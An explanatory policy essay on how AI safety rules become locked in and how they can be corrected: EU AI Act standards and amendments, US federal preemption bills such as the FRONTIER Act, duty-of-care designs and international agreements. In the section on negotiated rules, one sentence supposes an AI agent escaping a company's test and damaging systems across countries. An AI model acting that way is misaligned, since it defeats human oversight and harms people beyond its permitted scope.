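*Path dependence* means that earlier choices make some later options harder to adopt, so people may keep an arrangement they wouldn't choose if they were starting over. The economist Paul David's best-known example, from 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists kept because they had already learned it. Other economists later disputed that any rival layout was much better, and a rule can also survive because it is good.

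Suppose that safety tests A and B each cost $10 million to set up, and that A prevents $20 million of harm a year and B prevents $24 million. A regulator starting from nothing would choose B. If developers already use A, switching to B costs $10 million and prevents an extra $4 million of harm a year, so it takes two and a half years to recover the cost. If new models will make both tests obsolete within two years, keeping A is better. If B would remain useful for ten years, switching is worthwhile, but developers may still resist it because they pay the $10 million while the public gets most of the benefit.

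Technical standards also make a global default harder to change. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a *harmonised standard*, a specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Frontier developers can rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard exists. Once it does, companies will design their tests and software around it, and a committee will have to agree on every revision.

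Some businesses will also depend on the existing test. The GDPR created a market for consent tools, and Illinois will create one for audits from 2028. An auditor that checks whether developers follow their written frameworks has little reason to argue that frameworks are the wrong thing to check.

Copied statutes create a different difficulty. A developer that meets the highest demand on every point will add a test as soon as one jurisdiction requires it, but can drop a bad test only when every jurisdiction has stopped requiring it. Suppose that four jurisdictions require the same bad test, and each has a 30% chance per year of replacing it with a better one. After three years, the chance that at least one has done so is

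1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 99%

but the chance that all four have is only

(1 − 0.7³)⁴ ≈ 19%

Developers will therefore often have to run both tests for years, which uses up specialists' time.

Good rules are also harder to undo once other jurisdictions have copied them. Only the EU starts its safety duties at 10^25 operations, so it could loosen the worldwide default by raising its threshold to 10^26, without a vote anywhere else. It could not remove the duty to publish a safety framework from the default this way, because California and New York also impose that duty.

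### Who can change the rules for frontier models

| Route | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about a particular model | The Scientific Panel raises it and the AI Office decides what to do | Weeks or months |
| New EU computing threshold | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months |
| Revised Code of Practice | Experts draft it, the EU assesses it and each company chooses whether to sign | More than nine months for the original |
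| Amended AI Act | The Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the 2026 amendments, over three years for the Act itself |
| Amended state law | Each state's legislature and governor | Often one yearly session per state |

The Scientific Panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The office can then investigate the model or designate it as a systemic-risk model. An alert can't add a fifth risk to the four named in the Code, but the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks is broader than that list, so the office can still ask about an unlisted hazard. According to Uuk, the panel's leaders met the EU's AI Board and its Advisory Forum in November to explore how they could work together.

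The Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold, and the Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the number outdated. The Commission expects to review the Code at least every two years, which would mean a full review by mid-2027. The first version came out about two months after its legal deadline. Companies can refuse to sign a revision they dislike.

State officials have less room to make corrections. California reviews each year which models and developers count as frontier, but the review leads only to recommendations. New York's financial regulator can add reporting requirements itself, but in all three states only the legislature can change the definition of catastrophic risk. Adding cyberattacks that a person supervises to that definition would therefore take three separate amendments, although developers might extend their tests everywhere after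 the first.

Older fields have usually taken much longer to repair a known fault.

| Correction | Starting point | Completion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-road test for new types of car in the EU | Researchers had reported the gap by 2011 | September 2017 | 6 years |
| On-road limits in China and India | Same reports | 2023 | 12 years |
| EU listing of BPS as a substance of very high concern | Review of its hormonal activity, 2015 | 2023 | 8 years |
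| EU restriction of PFAS as a family | Reports of the substitute GenX in a river, by 2016 | 2027 at the earliest | At least 10 years |
| 2026 amendments to the AI Act | Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |

The comparison favors the AI Act because the bottom row starts with a formal proposal, while the others start with evidence of a problem. The 2026 amendments also mostly gave companies relief they wanted, whereas carmakers and chemical producers had reasons to resist the other corrections. The EU can amend its AI law within a year when enough governments and companies want the change, but it has not yet had to add a costly duty for frontier developers against their wishes.

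### What the EU loosened in 2026

The EU's AI Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. They postponed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices by a year to 2 August 2028.

Some effects of this delay will be permanent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep using it for years while it remains exempt, much as drivers kept the diesels they had bought before the on-road test.

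The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must only support that understanding, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Machinery makers have fewer obligations, and firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

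But the same law made other rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that create sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The law also gave the AI Office sole supervision of products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and clearer powers to inspect companies on site.

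The safety duties for general-purpose models didn't change, probably because developers already had a way to comply. Orrick names technical standards as one driver of the high-risk delay, since companies can't easily follow a rule whose details are missing. Frontier developers had the Code, and most of the large Western ones had already done much of the work, so they had less to gain from a postponement than a hospital supplier still waiting for its standard. Path dependence may have protected the part of the Act that matters most for catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach can't explain the decision, because it became public about two weeks after the EU signed the final text.

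### Federal floors and ceilings

A *floor* is a rule that lets other authorities set stricter requirements, while a *ceiling* forbids them from doing so. Federal vehicle standards are a ceiling for most states, which may depart from them only by copying California's. The frontier AI laws of California and Illinois are also ceilings, because they bar cities in those states from regulating the same matters.

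If federal law set only a minimum standard, any state could fix a gap in the rules for frontier models, and developers might then apply the fix everywhere. If federal law instead barred states from setting stricter rules, only Congress could fix the gap. The EU could still demand more in either case.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the idea of overriding them soon returned. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, but not on their use, for three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing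 state laws from overriding them. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current minimum standard into a federal maximum. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes the override as applying to new state laws. But *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists the three existing laws among those the bill would displace. The bill also drops the draft's three-year limit, and Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the override would now be permanent.

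Senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that would let the government stop the release of an unsafe model, subject to appeal in federal court, and would override state AI laws.

| Proposal | State frontier laws | Duration of override | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Overridden, with other laws on model development | Three years | Draft only, reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
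| FRONTIER Act | Overridden on audits, transparency and incident reports | No end date | Introduced in the House, not law |
| Senate negotiations | Overridden | Not public | No law passed |

All three would override stronger state rules for frontier safety. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will decide which proposals get a hearing after that.

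A ceiling can be stricter than the state laws it replaces. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge every six months whether their safety frameworks are adequate. No state requires that. Even the Illinois auditor checks only compliance. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A single law would spare developers duplicate reports and contradictory duties, which is the sponsors' main argument for it.

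The strongest objections concern the bill's timing and whether states could fix its gaps later. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Otherwise, the state duties could end while the Commerce Department is still writing the criteria for licensing verifiers. The bill also omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, and states might be unable to add them for frontier developers if courts read the bill's override of state law broadly.

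Illinois prepared for a weak federal standard, but only for one that leaves state laws in place. The California, New York and Illinois laws all let a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits at least as rigorous as its own. If Congress required only published frameworks and left state laws alone, a developer could use its federal paperwork in California and New York but would still need an auditor for Illinois. If Congress expressly overrode the state laws, the Illinois condition would have no force, because federal law prevails over state law.

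The FRONTIER Act might meet the condition for the largest developers, but its coverage differs from Illinois law. A company with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent $900 million on development over three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill, which applies only from $1 billion of such spending.

### Three ways to write the duty

A rule needs fewer corrections if it can deal with hazards that its drafters didn't foresee. The state laws use a fixed list of catastrophes, the EU adds a duty to search for unlisted risks, and the Senate negotiators have discussed a general duty of care.

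With a fixed list, companies know what they must do and a regulator can compare developers. The list also keeps a law about catastrophes from expanding to cover other harms. But somebody has to amend it whenever the evidence changes. For this reason, King argues that Congress should keep today's technical criteria out of statutes, and criticises one provision of the FRONTIER Act for breaking that principle. Officials could raise the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation.

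**Adding a duty to search** for unlisted hazards helps most where the list is slow to amend. Suppose an unlisted hazard causes $10 billion of harm a year until a rule covers it, and developers who search have a 30% chance of finding and removing it at the start. If legislators take six years to amend the list, as long as Europe took to change its diesel tests, the search reduces expected harm from $60 billion to $42 billion. If they take one year, the reduction is only $3 billion. The state laws, whose list is written into three statutes, therefore need such a duty more than the EU does.

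Developers have reasons to search only briefly, so someone has to check how seriously they looked. Licensed verifiers could do this, but under the FRONTIER Act each developer would choose and pay its own. King expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for incompetence, but they might also avoid strict ones. European carmakers had a similar choice, since they could choose which country's authority approved their cars. The main safeguard is the Commerce Department's power to withdraw a verifier's licence. In a separate proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government do the checking until a private market develops.

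A **general duty of care** requires a developer to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone has named the hazard. Such a duty doesn't go out of date, and it places responsibility on the people who know most about the model. California's legislature passed a version of it in 2024, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Nobody knows exactly what liability law requires until a court decides, which may be after the harm. It also gives companies too little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Giving officials the power to block a release would address this if they could tell in time which models to block. In a critique of another federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that even a mandatory test before release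 may achieve little if the evaluator can't stop the launch and the developer is allowed to go ahead once a deadline passes.

A duty of care may also be narrower than it sounds. Ted Cruz, one of the Senate negotiators, said the talks concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If the final text defined catastrophe that way, courts would apply the duty only to those two kinds of threat.

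The EU's combination of an Act and a Code looks easiest to correct. The Act contains a broad duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Code names the risks, and the EU can revise it without reopening the Act. American legislators could do the same by keeping the duty in the statute and letting an agency maintain the list of risks, subject to public consultation and a fixed review date. This would give the agency considerable power, and it would work only if the agency had enough experts to notice when the list had become outdated.

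### Rules that governments negotiate

When a rule spreads because companies want access to a large market, most of the people it affects have no vote on it. A treaty would give their governments a vote. It could also cover developers that earn little in Europe, if their own governments joined.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The call does not bind any government, and the deadline is very short, since the EU's members and Parliament needed more than three years to agree on the AI Act.

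A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It included six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help, since an agent that escapes from one company's test can damage systems in many countries. But the main developers that signed had mostly accepted stronger commitments in the EU's Code.

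The EU is also pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that officials in Brussels hope the American election result will make an agreement more likely. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three European civil society groups have asked EU leaders to support it.

A treaty can be even harder to correct than a copied statute if every member has to ratify each change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, partly avoids this problem. If consensus fails, its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits then bind every member without another ratification. Adding a new chemical takes longer. Industry replaced many of the banned substances with HFCs, which spare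 the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and members agreed to control them only in 2016. Governments could adopt a similar voting rule for frontier models, but they would first have to agree on limits to adjust, and the Paris Call contains none.
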